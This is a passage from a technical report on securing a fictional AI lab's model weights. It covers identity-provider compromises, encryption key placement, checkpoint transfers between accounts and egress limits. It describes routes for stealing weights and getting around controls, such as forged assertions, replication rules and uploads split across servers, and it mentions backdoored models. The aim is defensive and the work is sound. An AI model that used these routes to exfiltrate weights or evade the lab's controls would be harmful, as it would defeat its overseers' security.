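Group membership determines a person's roles, so an administrator of the identity provider can add anyone to the custodians' group without changing an AWS policy. The same administrator could join both that group and the key administrators' group, and then open a checkpoint and decrypt it. The lab's map of permissions therefore has to include these administrators, with a blast radius of 30 checkpoints each.

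Suppose the lab grows to 20 accounts. If each had its own sign-in system, with an independent 1% chance per year of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 18%, but the chance of all 20 failing together would be practically zero. A single shared provider with the same 1% risk would fail much less often, but each failure would open all 20 accounts. The expected number of compromised accounts is 0.2 a year either way.

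Sharing an identity provider is a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary accounts. The risk to the weights account alone is 1% whether it uses the shared provider or a separate one. A separate provider lowers that risk only if it is harder to break than the shared one, or if an attacker has to break both.

Programs such as training jobs and model servers are less exposed on AWS because they get their roles from AWS itself. On Azure, they depend on Entra, just as staff do.

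### A stolen session

Okta is an identity provider with more than 18,000 customers. Its support staff often ask customers for a HAR file, a recording of browser traffic that helps staff reproduce a fault. These files can include session tokens, which Okta (2023) warned could let an attacker impersonate the user.

In September 2023 an intruder entered Okta's support system with a service account's credentials. According to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop and saved the account's password to that profile. Someone probably then compromised the profile or a personal device.

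The intruder in Okta's support system reached files belonging to 134 customers and used session tokens in those files to hijack the sessions of five of them. According to Krebs on Security (2023), an attacker could use the stolen tokens to add or change authorized users, which would turn a short-lived session into lasting access. The support system was separate from Okta's production service, but this didn't protect the five customers because the tokens were for live production sessions.

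Customers noticed the attack before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, and Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. The security company BeyondTrust sent its own report on October 2 and supplied the attacker's network address on October 13. Okta used that address to find the service account. Okta's investigators had missed the downloads because the intruder opened files through a different tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta disabled the account on October 17 and revoked the stolen tokens over the next two days.

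The lab would have to revoke the custodian's session, since changing the password may leave the old session working. It would have to do this in both the identity provider and AWS, because ending the session with the identity provider doesn't cancel credentials that AWS has already issued, which can last up to 12 hours.

### A reset factor or a changed group

A factor is anything a person uses to prove their identity when signing in, such as a password, a phone code or a security key. People lose phones and keys, so someone has to be able to replace them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned of attackers who call employees and support staff. In several recent incidents, the attackers persuaded support staff to reset a victim's factors or enroll a device the attackers controlled. They then used that one identity to move through email, documents, customer records and personnel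 systems, usually without installing malware.

Other callers trick the employee directly. Microsoft (2026) has tracked such intrusions since May and published a timeline of one. Two minutes after the first sign-in attempt, the attacker was listing the applications assigned to the employee. A minute later the attacker reached a service for approving requests, and within 16 minutes had signed in to email, document sites, a virtual desktop portal and an internal workflow application. (The sign-in logs don't prove that the attacker opened anything there.)

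Across these intrusions, attackers typically registered their own phone number or authenticator app so they could sign in again without the victim. They copied files over hours or days, at fewer than 1,000 an hour, probably to blend in with normal work. A lab that stores each checkpoint as a few hundred large files would need alerts based on bytes copied, because alerts based on file counts could miss the theft of a whole model.

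Microsoft tells companies to end such an intrusion by revoking sessions, resetting credentials and removing the authentication factors that the attacker added. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident response business, focuses on the help desk. Before a reset, staff should see the caller on live video with a government ID, get separate approval from the caller's manager, and call back on a known number. An employee number does not prove the caller's identity, because the attackers have such details from earlier breaches. With only ten custodians, the lab can require them to come in person for a reset.

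None of this stops a dishonest administrator, who can reset a factor or change a group without telephoning anyone.

### A stolen signing key

The US government attributes the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in December 2020, to the same Russian intelligence service as the Midnight Blizzard break-in at Microsoft. The hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. At some victims, they then stole the private key that the organization's federation server used to sign SAML assertions. With that key, they could forge an assertion for any user that Microsoft's cloud services would accept, which gave them access to email and other cloud data without a password or second factor.

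To stop the forgeries, victims had to remove the intruders from the federation server, replace the signing key and make sure connected services no longer accepted the old one. Resetting every password would not have stopped them. When someone signs in with a forged assertion, the cloud service records a sign-in for which the identity provider has no matching record. The lab can spot this only if it collects and compares both logs.

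Sign-in servers also hold other secrets. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Hacker Breaches Apereo CAS Servers, Steals About 9,000 MFA Secrets* (2026) describes attacks on three organizations that ran Apereo CAS, an open-source single sign-on server. The attacker stole cryptographic keys and about 9,000 seeds for authenticator apps. An app calculates its six-digit codes from its seed, so a thief with the seed can calculate the same codes until the user gets a new seed.

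A lab that runs its own identity provider can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. An intruder on the server might still get the device to sign forged assertions, but couldn't copy the key and forge assertions elsewhere.

### A flaw in the provider's service

In July 2025 a security researcher found a way to act as any user in almost any Entra tenant, including its Global Administrators. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the attack:

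1. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when they contacted each other. The researcher obtained one in a test tenant.
2. The researcher wrapped it in an unsigned token that named a different tenant and a user there.
3. An old programming interface, Azure AD Graph, failed to check that the tenants matched and treated the researcher as that user.

An attacker needed only the tenant's ID, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users. Microsoft assigned these numbers in increasing order, so an attacker could have guessed one in minutes to hours. The attacker could then look up a Global Administrator, impersonate that person and take control of the tenant's Azure subscriptions. Reading the directory left no logs, and the log entries that changes usually left looked much like the administrator's own work.

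No setting in a customer's tenant could block the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after the report and found no sign of abuse in its records. MITRE lists the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, with a severity of 10 out of 10.

A second Entra tenant would not have protected the lab's weights from this flaw. Guest accounts would have made things worse, because an attacker could read a guest's internal number in one tenant and use it to impersonate them in the guest's home tenant. Custodians whose home accounts are in a weights tenant should therefore not be guests in the research tenant.

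If the weights are on AWS or Google Cloud, the lab can choose a different company's identity provider for them, but on Azure it can't avoid using Entra.

### What each remedy stops

The judgments in this table are inferences from the federation steps and the four failures:

| Remedy | Stolen session | Reset factor or changed group | Stolen signing key | Provider flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound sign-in | Stops phishing, but not theft after sign-in | Only if resets require it too | No | No |
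| Device-bound sessions | Yes, unless the attacker controls the device | No | No | No |
| Separate directory for weights | Yes, if the session is from the main directory | Yes, if it has its own administrators | Yes, if it has its own key | Only with a different provider |
| Approval checked outside the main provider | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the flaw opens the cloud account directly |
| Two people for group changes | Only for administrators' sessions | Yes, if the rule covers resets | No | No |

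Hardware-bound sign-in uses a security key or a passkey, which ties each response to the website's address, so a fake site can't pass the response on to the real one. Okta's *Threat actors* describes attackers who use phishing pages to tell users their key is defective, hoping they will choose a weaker factor. This works only if the user has a weaker factor and the company's policy accepts it.

Since April 2026, callers have also targeted passkey setup, according to *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026). The victim follows a fake setup page while the attacker probably registers a passkey in the victim's real account. Microsoft's genuine email about the new passkey then seems to confirm that the setup worked. Okta, which published the analysis, had not directly observed a compromised Microsoft account.

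The lab can require an existing hardware key and a managed laptop before anyone adds another authentication factor. If custodians each have two keys, they can lose one without needing the help desk. SC Media has published a proposal to block large downloads and other dangerous actions for 30 to 60 minutes after someone adds a factor, unless a second person approves them sooner. A full day seems better for custodians, since they should rarely need a checkpoint urgently and the account's real owner gets more time to notice the new factor.

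**Device-bound sessions** make a stolen token useless on another machine. After its breach, Okta introduced a weaker version that forces administrators to sign in again when their network changes. A stronger version ties the session to a key in the laptop's security chip. Neither helps if the attacker works from the custodian's own laptop, and binding the provider's session doesn't automatically bind the credentials that AWS issues afterwards.

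If the requester and the approver both sign in through the same identity provider, an attacker who controls that provider can act as both and defeat two-party control. Requiring approval outside the main provider fixes this weakness.

The lab could store the approvers' public keys in the weights account. An approver would use a hardware key to sign a short statement naming the requester, the checkpoint and an end time, and a small program in the weights account would check the signature before granting access. An attacker with only a forged assertion would then be refused access, and the main identity provider's administrators couldn't add approvers. If the lab only recorded approvals somewhere else, the records would help investigators but wouldn't stop a theft.

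Requiring two people to approve group changes is probably the cheapest remedy for a single dishonest or hijacked administrator. It does not protect against a stolen signing key, because an attacker with the key can forge an assertion for any role the provider is allowed to grant.

### Is a second directory worth the trouble?

A neglected second identity system can be easier to break into than the main one. In September 2026, Apereo warned in its *CAS Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) that anyone could run commands on any server running CAS 7.3, without a password, by sending a specially written request to its public login page. Apereo issued another bulletin on December 4, and CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Apereo CAS* (2026) lists updates for versions 7.3 and 8. A lab that ran CAS only for its weights would have had to install both sets of fixes quickly, on a server that few of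 its staff use.

Old accounts are a more ordinary problem. When a custodian leaves, the personnel department probably has the main account closed the same day, but someone has to remember to close the one that the central identity provider doesn't manage. Mandiant advises companies to limit such accounts.

A separate directory also adds little protection if custodians use it from the laptop on which they read email, since an attacker who compromises that laptop can wait for them to sign in to both directories. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends dedicated workstations, with no email or web browsing, for all privileged access.

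The lab should still have a second directory, but only for people whose accounts an attacker could use to reach the weights. These include the ten custodians, the three key administrators, the engineers who can enter the training, evaluation and inference accounts, the pipeline maintainers, and the people who run the AWS management account, who can remove the policies that protect the weights. The final approval for code that runs in the training account also has to come through the second directory. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the main directory could write the code as one researcher and approve it as another.

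The directory might list 40 people, few enough for someone to check by hand every week. If a company other than the main provider hosted it, the lab would not have to patch a server. The directory needs no email, no connection to other applications and no password resets by telephone.

The lab should also require an active account in the main directory, so that a departed custodian loses access even if their other account remains. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure per year, the chance of both failing in the same year is 0.01%. The real chance would be higher because the same people use both. An outage at either provider would lock the custodians out, though jobs already running on AWS would continue.

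The 120 researchers can stay in just the main directory, because they don't enter any account that holds checkpoints. If the lab can't spare anyone to maintain a second directory, it would do better to strengthen the main one with hardware keys, in-person credential resets and two-person approval for group changes.

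## Keeping encryption keys in a separate account or outside the cloud

The lab's three key administrators never need to open a checkpoint, but they can decide who can decrypt one. Their control adds protection only if anyone reading a checkpoint needs permission from both them and the custodians. Whether both permissions are needed depends on where the keys are stored and which program requests their use.

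### One checkpoint and two keys

Cloud storage services usually use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a key service such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which uses it inside tamper-resistant hardware. KMS handles only the short data key, so a 2 TB checkpoint never passes through that hardware.

Suppose a training job saves a checkpoint to the weights bucket. AWS describes the steps:

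1. S3, the storage service, asks KMS for a data key.
2. KMS generates one and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
3. S3 encrypts the checkpoint with the readable copy, then removes that copy from memory.
4. S3 stores the encrypted copy of the data key with the checkpoint.

When a program later requests the checkpoint, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS to decrypt. KMS returns the readable key, and S3 uses it to decrypt the checkpoint and then delivers it. S3 also checks that the program itself has permission to decrypt with that master key, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

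The lab has to set up this arrangement deliberately, because by default S3 encrypts files with keys it manages, and a reader needs no separate key permission. If a training job refers to the master key by an alias (a nickname), KMS looks up that alias in the job's own account, so the job could encrypt a checkpoint under a key that the training account controls. A bucket policy that accepts only the master key's full identifier prevents this.

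Jobs that only write checkpoints still need permission to decrypt, because a 2 TB file has to be uploaded to S3 in parts and AWS requires both encryption and decryption permissions for multipart uploads. The lab therefore has to rely on the bucket policy to stop these jobs from reading other checkpoints.

### Two policies and two teams

When the master key is in the keys account, the evaluation program needs permission from two teams outside its own account. The custodians control the bucket policy, and the key administrators control the key policy. As with the bucket, the program's own role must also allow it to use the key, according to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026).

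If a custodian mistakenly adds all 120 researchers to the bucket policy, they still can't read anything as long as the key policy names only the evaluation program's role. A similar mistake by a key administrator is harmless if the bucket policy is correct. Someone gains access by mistake only if both teams wrongly allow the same reader. But if both policies name the whole research account, that account's administrators choose the readers, and the second policy adds no protection.

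Other accounts can use a key in the keys account but can't delete it, because granting another account permission to schedule deletion has no effect in KMS. KMS also logs each use in both the caller's account and the key's account, so if an intruder tampers with one log, the other still has a record.

AWS generally recommends keeping keys in the accounts that use them unless a company can explain why it needs a central key account. It says a central account can reduce accidental deletion and keep local administrators from expanding their own access. The second reason seems sufficient to justify a central account for weights. The separation adds little protection, though, if one person can access both the keys and the encrypted data, as an engineer could in the 2022 breach of the password manager company LastPass.

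Google Cloud and Azure storage services normally access the key through an identity that belongs to the service or the storage account, so a reader needs permission for the file but not for the key. Moving the key to another project or subscription protects it from deletion and lets the key's administrators cut off access for everyone, but it doesn't add a second permission check for each reader.

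The lab can add that check with client-side encryption, which means encrypting checkpoints before uploading them. The storage service then holds a file it can't decrypt, and each program that loads the checkpoint has to call the key service itself. The lab has to write and maintain the encryption code, but it gets the same two-team control on all three clouds.

### Four places for the master key

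The lab could keep the master key in the weights account, in a dedicated key account, in a hardware module leased from the provider, or outside the cloud. To keep it outside the cloud, the lab could use the AWS feature described in *External key stores*, Google Cloud's External Key Manager, or the newer Azure feature described in Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*. The table assumes that each reader of the weights needs permission to use the key, as on AWS or with client-side encryption. Its latency entries for the first three locations are inferences.

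| Place | Who can decrypt | Who can destroy the key | What an outage does | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights account | Readers in both policies, which one administrator may be able to edit | That administrator | A key service failure blocks new reads | A short call within one region |
| Key account | Readers that both teams allow | The key administrators | Same as above | Same as above |
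| Leased module | Readers that the key's access rules allow | The key's or module's administrators | A module failure blocks new reads | A short call, if the module has enough capacity |
| External store | Readers that both the cloud policy and the lab's external system allow | Administrators on either side | A failure of the external system or its connection blocks new reads | A trip outside the cloud for each call |

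Azure's Managed HSM is a leased module that only one customer uses. Its access rules are separate from Azure's general roles, so a Global Administrator who takes a role in the weights subscription doesn't automatically get permission to use the key. But without client-side encryption, that administrator can still take a role that reads stored files, and the storage service will decrypt them. To recover a failed module, the lab needs several private keys that its staff hold offline, so it should decide in advance who keeps them.

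With an external key store on AWS or Google Cloud, each data key is encrypted twice, once with a key inside the cloud and once with a key outside it, so neither the cloud nor the external system can decrypt it alone. The lab can also set its external system to refuse requests that the cloud's policies allow. An intruder who takes over the AWS management account could perhaps rewrite the key policy, but not the external system's rules. But the intruder could still try to take over a role that both systems allow.

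An external key lets a lab stop new decryption by disconnecting the key, but it does not hide weights from the provider while they are in use. With AWS's ordinary storage encryption, KMS still gives the unencrypted data key to S3, which decrypts the file. An external key also creates a new risk of losing the weights, because nobody can decrypt the checkpoints without it. On AWS, deleting the key material in KMS also makes them unrecoverable, even if the lab still has the external key.

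AWS and Microsoft advise most customers against external keys. AWS says the risks to availability and speed outweigh the perceived security benefit for most workloads. Microsoft recommends external keys only where a rule or contract requires them. Its external key feature is in preview with restricted access, and the hardware vendor Securosys announced a connector for it in July 2026.

Keeping keys outside the cloud adds a delay that depends on how often programs request decryption. AWS recommends a network round trip of at most 35 milliseconds to the external key system. According to Futurex's *Cloud key management*, AWS also wants that system to handle 1,800 requests a second and respond within 250 milliseconds. If 100 model servers each load a 2 TB checkpoint at the same time, and every 64 MB read triggers a decryption call, they make about 3.1 million calls, which take nearly half an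 hour at 1,800 a second.

Amazon S3 can make fewer KMS calls by reusing a bucket key for a limited time. This can reduce the cost of those calls by up to 99%, but the key log then records the bucket instead of the file. With client-side encryption, a server can decrypt the data key once and use it for the whole checkpoint, so the 35-millisecond delay hardly matters.

For this lab, a dedicated key account is probably the best choice for checkpoints in daily use. The lab could keep the key for old checkpoints offline without running an external system. AWS lets customers import their own key material into KMS and delete it at any time, so the lab could import the material when someone needs an old checkpoint and delete it afterwards. The lab would need secure copies elsewhere, because losing the material would make the checkpoint unreadable.

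### Why a compromised job still gets the weights

The main objection to separate keys is that every job that uses the weights needs to decrypt them. If an attacker controls the training job, the key service receives a valid request from an approved role and allows it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the master key or learn where it is. Moving the key also doesn't help once the model is running, because the weights are already unencrypted in accelerator memory.

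In the earlier build-pipeline chain, for example, the key administrators would have to let the deployment role decrypt checkpoints to copy them to the model servers. Researchers who can reach that role through a build job could still access every checkpoint. Separate keys reduce the blast radius only when the key policy excludes someone whom the bucket policy allows. A key policy that copies the bucket policy's list of readers protects against later mistakes, but not against a reader already on the list.

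### Releasing keys to approved machines and code

The lab can partly answer this objection by checking the machine and its code as well as the role. This check requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory the operating system can't read. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a measurement of the code that started there. Any change to that code changes the measurement.

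Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to release a data key to such an environment:

1. The model server loads the encrypted checkpoint into the protected environment and opens a secure connection to the key service.
2. It sends the encrypted data key and an attestation, which includes a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. If they match its policy, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.
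4. The protected environment has the matching private key, so it can recover the data key and decrypt the checkpoint.

This requires client-side encryption, since S3 would otherwise decrypt the checkpoint before the server received it. If an attacker steals the model server's credentials and calls the key service from another machine, the service does not release the key. It also withholds the key if the attacker adds code to the server that copies the weights, then restarts it, because the server's measurement no longer matches the expected value.

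Attestation doesn't help if the approved code has a flaw. An attacker who exploits the flaw after the server starts could read the decrypted weights from inside the protected environment. The lab also has to withdraw approval from old versions, or an attacker can start a version with a known flaw and request the key. Someone who tampers with the build system could get malicious code approved as a normal release.

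The people who control the key policy remain a risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and their key, and edits the policy to allow decryption from anywhere. Keeping the key in a separate account makes this attack harder if that account has different administrators. The lab could also run its own key server outside the cloud provider's control, but it would have to protect the server and write the code that checks attestations.

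A third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the master key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. This setup is difficult on machines whose protected environments have no permanent storage, because the key service may have to stay running to avoid losing its keys.

Attested key release suits inference better than training. The program that loads a model for inference can stay the same across many checkpoints, so reviewers can examine it closely. Training code changes often, and each change to the measured code needs a new approval. The lab could approve a general program that runs whatever code researchers submit, but the attestation would then give little assurance about what happens to the weights. Interpretability research has the same problem.

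Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Priorities* that work on confidential computing, the general name for these hardware protections, focuses mainly on inference. They described a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and reported joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure and between Amazon and Anthropic on AWS.

#### Which accelerators support it

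Gekker and colleagues point to NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300 with SEV-SNP, and AWS's Nitro and Trainium for current work. The H100 has its own confidential mode, while SEV-SNP and Nitro protect the host computer or its virtual machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a design that protects only the host may send data to the accelerator unencrypted. A lab should therefore check the whole data path, including the links between accelerators, before relying on a product's "confidential" label.

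NVIDIA's newer B200 also has a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on one eight-GPU server with the mode on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, and training lost 10% to 13%. Poorly suited software or workloads lost 30% to 40%. Much of the inference slowdown came from sending commands to the GPU one at a time, because each command took about 12 microseconds longer with the mode on. Grouping the commands removed most of that delay.

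Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead, and they didn't test whether the protection holds against an attack. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on the H100, an older chip. The tests used different hardware and models, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the newer chip.

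Neither result covers the fictional lab's largest job. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 TB of usable memory, so a 2 TB model needs more than one server unless the lab compresses it. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode.

Sources also disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say it does, while Jain and colleagues say the weights are unencrypted there and the hardware blocks unauthorized access. The lab should plan for unencrypted weights, especially since Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds. If Jain and colleagues are right, confidential mode can keep out a compromised operating system, but someone who can physically probe the memory might still recover the weights. Jain and colleagues also reported that most inference ran without confidential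 mode.

### After a suspected theft

Suppose the key administrators see in the key log that someone used the evaluation role to decrypt checkpoints at night, when no evaluation was running. They can remove that role from the key policy, which blocks its new decryption calls without interrupting other jobs. If they don't know which roles the intruder controls, they can disable the master key for everyone.

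After a key is disabled, model servers keep running because the weights are already in memory, and an AWS service may keep using a data key it has already obtained. But a training run that crashes can't reload its checkpoint. If one master key protects all 30 checkpoints, the lab has to choose between leaving the intruder a way in and stopping most of its work. Separate master keys let the lab cut off access to one checkpoint at a time.

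Deleting a master key is slower because AWS imposes a waiting period of seven to 30 days. Nobody can use the key during that time, though an administrator can cancel the deletion. Imported key material has no waiting period. The lab should normally disable the key first, since deletion would also make its own encrypted backups unreadable.

Rekeying replaces the key that protects a stored checkpoint. Since January 2026, AWS has let customers do this without moving the file, according to its *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026). S3 keeps the same data key but re-encrypts it under a new master key, leaving the checkpoint unchanged. AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* says this usually takes milliseconds, whatever the file's size.

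The lab should prepare for several restrictions before an incident:

- By default, the new master key must belong to the same account as the bucket. A lab with a separate keys account has to ask AWS Support to allow keys from other accounts in its organization.
- Rekeying fails on files under a retention lock or legal hold. The lab can lift some locks first, but AWS doesn't allow rekeying under the strictest kind, compliance mode.
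- Replicated copies don't change automatically, so the lab has to rekey each copy separately.
- The job needs to decrypt the old data key. If the lab has disabled the old master key, it must enable it again briefly, with a policy that allows only the rekeying job.

The rekeying job doesn't need permission to download the checkpoint. AWS's sample policy lets the job use the keys and update the file's encryption, but not read the file. If a checkpoint uses client-side encryption, the lab needs its own program to replace the master key, because S3 can't access the checkpoint's data key.

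If an attacker has the unencrypted data key, changing the master key isn't enough. The lab also has to replace the data key, which means decrypting and re-encrypting the whole checkpoint. At 1 gigabyte per second, this takes about 33 minutes for one checkpoint and nearly 17 hours for all 30, processed one after another. The new encryption protects only the lab's copies, not any the attacker has already taken.

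| What the attacker has | Revoking access | Rekeying and destroying the old master key |
|---|---|---|
| A session that can read checkpoints | Stops new reads | Stops new reads only if the session can't use the new key |
| An encrypted checkpoint and its encrypted data key | Blocks decryption through the key service | Makes later decryption much harder |
| An encrypted checkpoint and its readable data key | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
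| A decrypted checkpoint | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

Destroying the old master key is most useful when someone has copied encrypted checkpoints and hopes to obtain the key later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can keep such files until the key service is compromised or the encryption becomes breakable. Destroying the key protects the files against a later compromise of the key service, provided no copy of the key survives, but not against a break in the encryption.

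A thief who downloads from S3 with a valid session usually gets a decrypted checkpoint, and changing the keys afterward does not affect that copy. OpenAI's key replacement after the July 2026 incident had the same limit. The lab should therefore save the key and storage logs before changing anything, and treat every checkpoint read in full during the suspicious session as stolen.

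## Moving checkpoints between training, evaluation and inference accounts

The lab's checkpoints go from the training account to the weights account for storage, and from there to the evaluation and inference accounts. Each move needs a cross-account grant and creates another copy to protect. A move can also open a return path for results, and an attacker who controls an evaluation job can try to send weights out through it with the scores.

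### Push, pull, broker or interface

Suppose the evaluation account needs a new checkpoint from the training account. The lab could arrange this in four ways.

In a push, an administrator of the evaluation account lets the training job's role write to a bucket in that account. The job uploads the checkpoint, and the evaluation program reads it using its own role.

In a pull, the checkpoint stays in a bucket in the training account. That account's administrator allows the evaluation program's role to read the checkpoint, and the program downloads it when needed.

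A broker is a small service that runs in its own account, here called the transfer account. Someone sends it the name of a checkpoint and a destination from a fixed list. The broker checks that the transfer has been approved, then assumes a role that can read only that checkpoint and write only to that destination. It copies the file and lets the role expire.

When evaluation runs through an interface, the inference account loads the checkpoint. The evaluation program sends test questions to that account and receives answers, so the evaluation account never gets the checkpoint file.

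| Pattern | Credential that crosses the boundary | Takeover of the source yields | Takeover of the receiver yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | The source can write to the receiver | The source's checkpoints, and a way to plant files in the receiver | Delivered checkpoints |
| Pull | The receiver can read from the source | The source's checkpoints, and a way to alter what the receiver fetches | Delivered checkpoints, and any others the role can read |
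| Broker | Only the broker can reach both | The source's checkpoints, and a way to submit altered ones | Delivered checkpoints |
| Interface | The receiver can send queries | The weights and the test questions | Answers |

Pull tends to become less secure over time, because administrators tire of editing the policy for every new checkpoint and grant the role access to the whole bucket. An attacker in the evaluation account can then read checkpoints that nobody planned to evaluate.

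A broker with standing access to everything would have a blast radius of 30, the same as the job scheduler's. The program in the weights account that checks approvers' signatures can prevent this by refusing to give the broker any role without a signed approval. An intruder in the broker could then steal or alter only the checkpoints that people approve during the intrusion. The broker is also easier to protect than a scheduler because it doesn't run researchers' code or need an internet connection.

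Keeping the weights file behind an interface doesn't stop outsiders from copying some of the model's capabilities. Exponential View's *The classified frontier* (2026) points out that a motivated outsider can query a model millions of times and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that document, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and really improves the copying model. At 10 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts come to 100 MB, so a bandwidth limit meant to stop the theft of weights wouldn't stop distillation, and the lab also needs to limit queries. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than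 the original, so a thief still has good reason to prefer the weights file.

The lab should offer the model's interface to everyone who can do their work through it, and use a broker to transfer the checkpoint file to accounts that need it. The training account can push its checkpoints only to a landing bucket in the transfer account, where no program runs them.

### A promotion path for the lab

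Promotion means moving a checkpoint on to its next use. The lab could do it like this:

1. The training job uploads the checkpoint to the landing bucket, which accepts each file name only once. Someone who takes over the job later can't replace a checkpoint that has already passed the checks.
2. The job also uploads a list of hashes, one for each part of the checkpoint, and signs the list with a key in the keys account. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The broker recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. This takes about as long as re-encrypting the whole checkpoint.
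3. The broker rejects any format that can contain code. Many older checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can run commands on the machine that opens it. Safetensors, a common replacement, stores only numbers and a description of them.
4. A job in the evaluation account scans the file for malware, on a machine that can reach nothing except the landing bucket.
5. A second person approves the transfer through the second directory. The signed approval names the hashes, the destination and an end time. If it gave only a file name, an attacker could swap the contents between the approval and the copy.
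6. The broker copies the checkpoint to its destination under a new key, so the key administrators can later cut off that account alone.
7. The broker's role expires and the lab deletes the landing copy. The training account deletes its own copy once the run no longer needs it.
8. The broker enters the new copy in an inventory, with its hashes, location, key, approver and deletion date.

When the lab later releases the model to customers, it repeats the path from the approval onward.

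A valid signature proves only that the training job's role signed the list. If an attacker controlled the job, the doctored checkpoint also has a valid signature. A malware scan won't find a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. The lab has to look for that in its evaluations, and may not find it.

The inventory grows faster than the number of checkpoints. If the lab backs up each of its 30 checkpoints, leaves a copy of each in the evaluation account and runs three released models in two regions, it has 96 stored copies, including the originals. Deleting the evaluation copies after each test would cut that total by nearly a third.

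The broker can record only the copies it makes, so the lab should regularly compare the inventory with what its buckets, disks and snapshots contain. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, which no cloud listing covers. The inventory should also include running servers, because deleting a file doesn't remove the model from a server's memory.

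Brown and colleagues also tested forensic watermarks, which are small changes to the weights that let an owner recognize a stolen copy. They found that the watermarks required few resources and were reasonably robust. The lab could mark each account's copy differently to identify which account a leaked model came from. But each marked copy would have different hashes, so the lab would have to sign it again.

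### Settings that leave access behind

A transfer can leave access in place after it ends. In older S3 buckets, a file can belong to the account that uploaded it rather than to the bucket's owner. The training account would then still own a checkpoint it pushed to the evaluation account's bucket, and could let others read it through an access list attached to the file. A review of the bucket policy would miss that list. Since April 2023, new buckets by default give the bucket's owner every file and ignore these lists. The lab can switch its older buckets to the same setting. Google Cloud's equivalent is uniform bucket-level access.

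On Azure, staff sometimes share a file through a shared access signature, a link with permission built in. Anyone who has the link can read the file until the link expires. If someone signed the link with the storage account's key, the lab may have to replace that key to cancel the link early.

Replication is riskier because it continues automatically. Suppose an engineer saves time by setting up a rule that copies every new file from the weights bucket to an evaluation bucket. A year later, the rule still copies each new checkpoint without a hash check or approval, and the evaluation account's administrators decide who can read the copies. S3 also doesn't replicate the permanent deletion of a specific object version, so the replica remains after the lab deletes the original.

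An intruder who can edit replication rules and assign a suitable role could use a rule to copy weights to an outside bucket without downloading a file. The lab should use a service control policy to deny replication changes on the weights bucket. It should also check for old versions of files, since a bucket with versioning keeps them after an ordinary deletion.

### How long a theft takes under an egress limit

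An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave an environment in a given time, turns the size of the weights against a thief. To send $B$ bytes over a connection of $r$ bits per second takes

$$t = \frac{8B}{r}$$

seconds. A 2 TB checkpoint takes about 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and about 18.5 days at 10 Mbit/s.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. They are relatively simple to enforce, even against a competent attacker. Even if the limit is too high to prevent a theft, the thief still has to control a substantial fraction of the upload bandwidth.

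The limit on outbound traffic has to cover a whole account, because an intruder who controls 100 servers, each allowed to send 10 Mbit/s, can have each send a different piece of the checkpoint and copy all of it in about 4.4 hours. The lab could route all outbound traffic through one proxy in its network account, which counts the bytes and stops sending at a daily total. A service control policy can keep administrators of the weights-handling accounts from opening another outbound route.

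This still leaves a large gap on a public cloud. A storage service can copy a file straight into another customer's bucket, and the proxy doesn't count it because the data never passes through the lab's network. The lab has to block these copies with permissions. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic limits bandwidth and also uses the cloud providers' policies to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

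### A separate route for approved copies

At 10 Mbit/s, the lab would need 18.5 days to deliver one new model to its inference account. It could raise the limit for each delivery, but an intruder could wait for the increase and then copy the model out in 27 minutes. An alert for large transfers would also go off at every release, and the staff would learn to ignore it.

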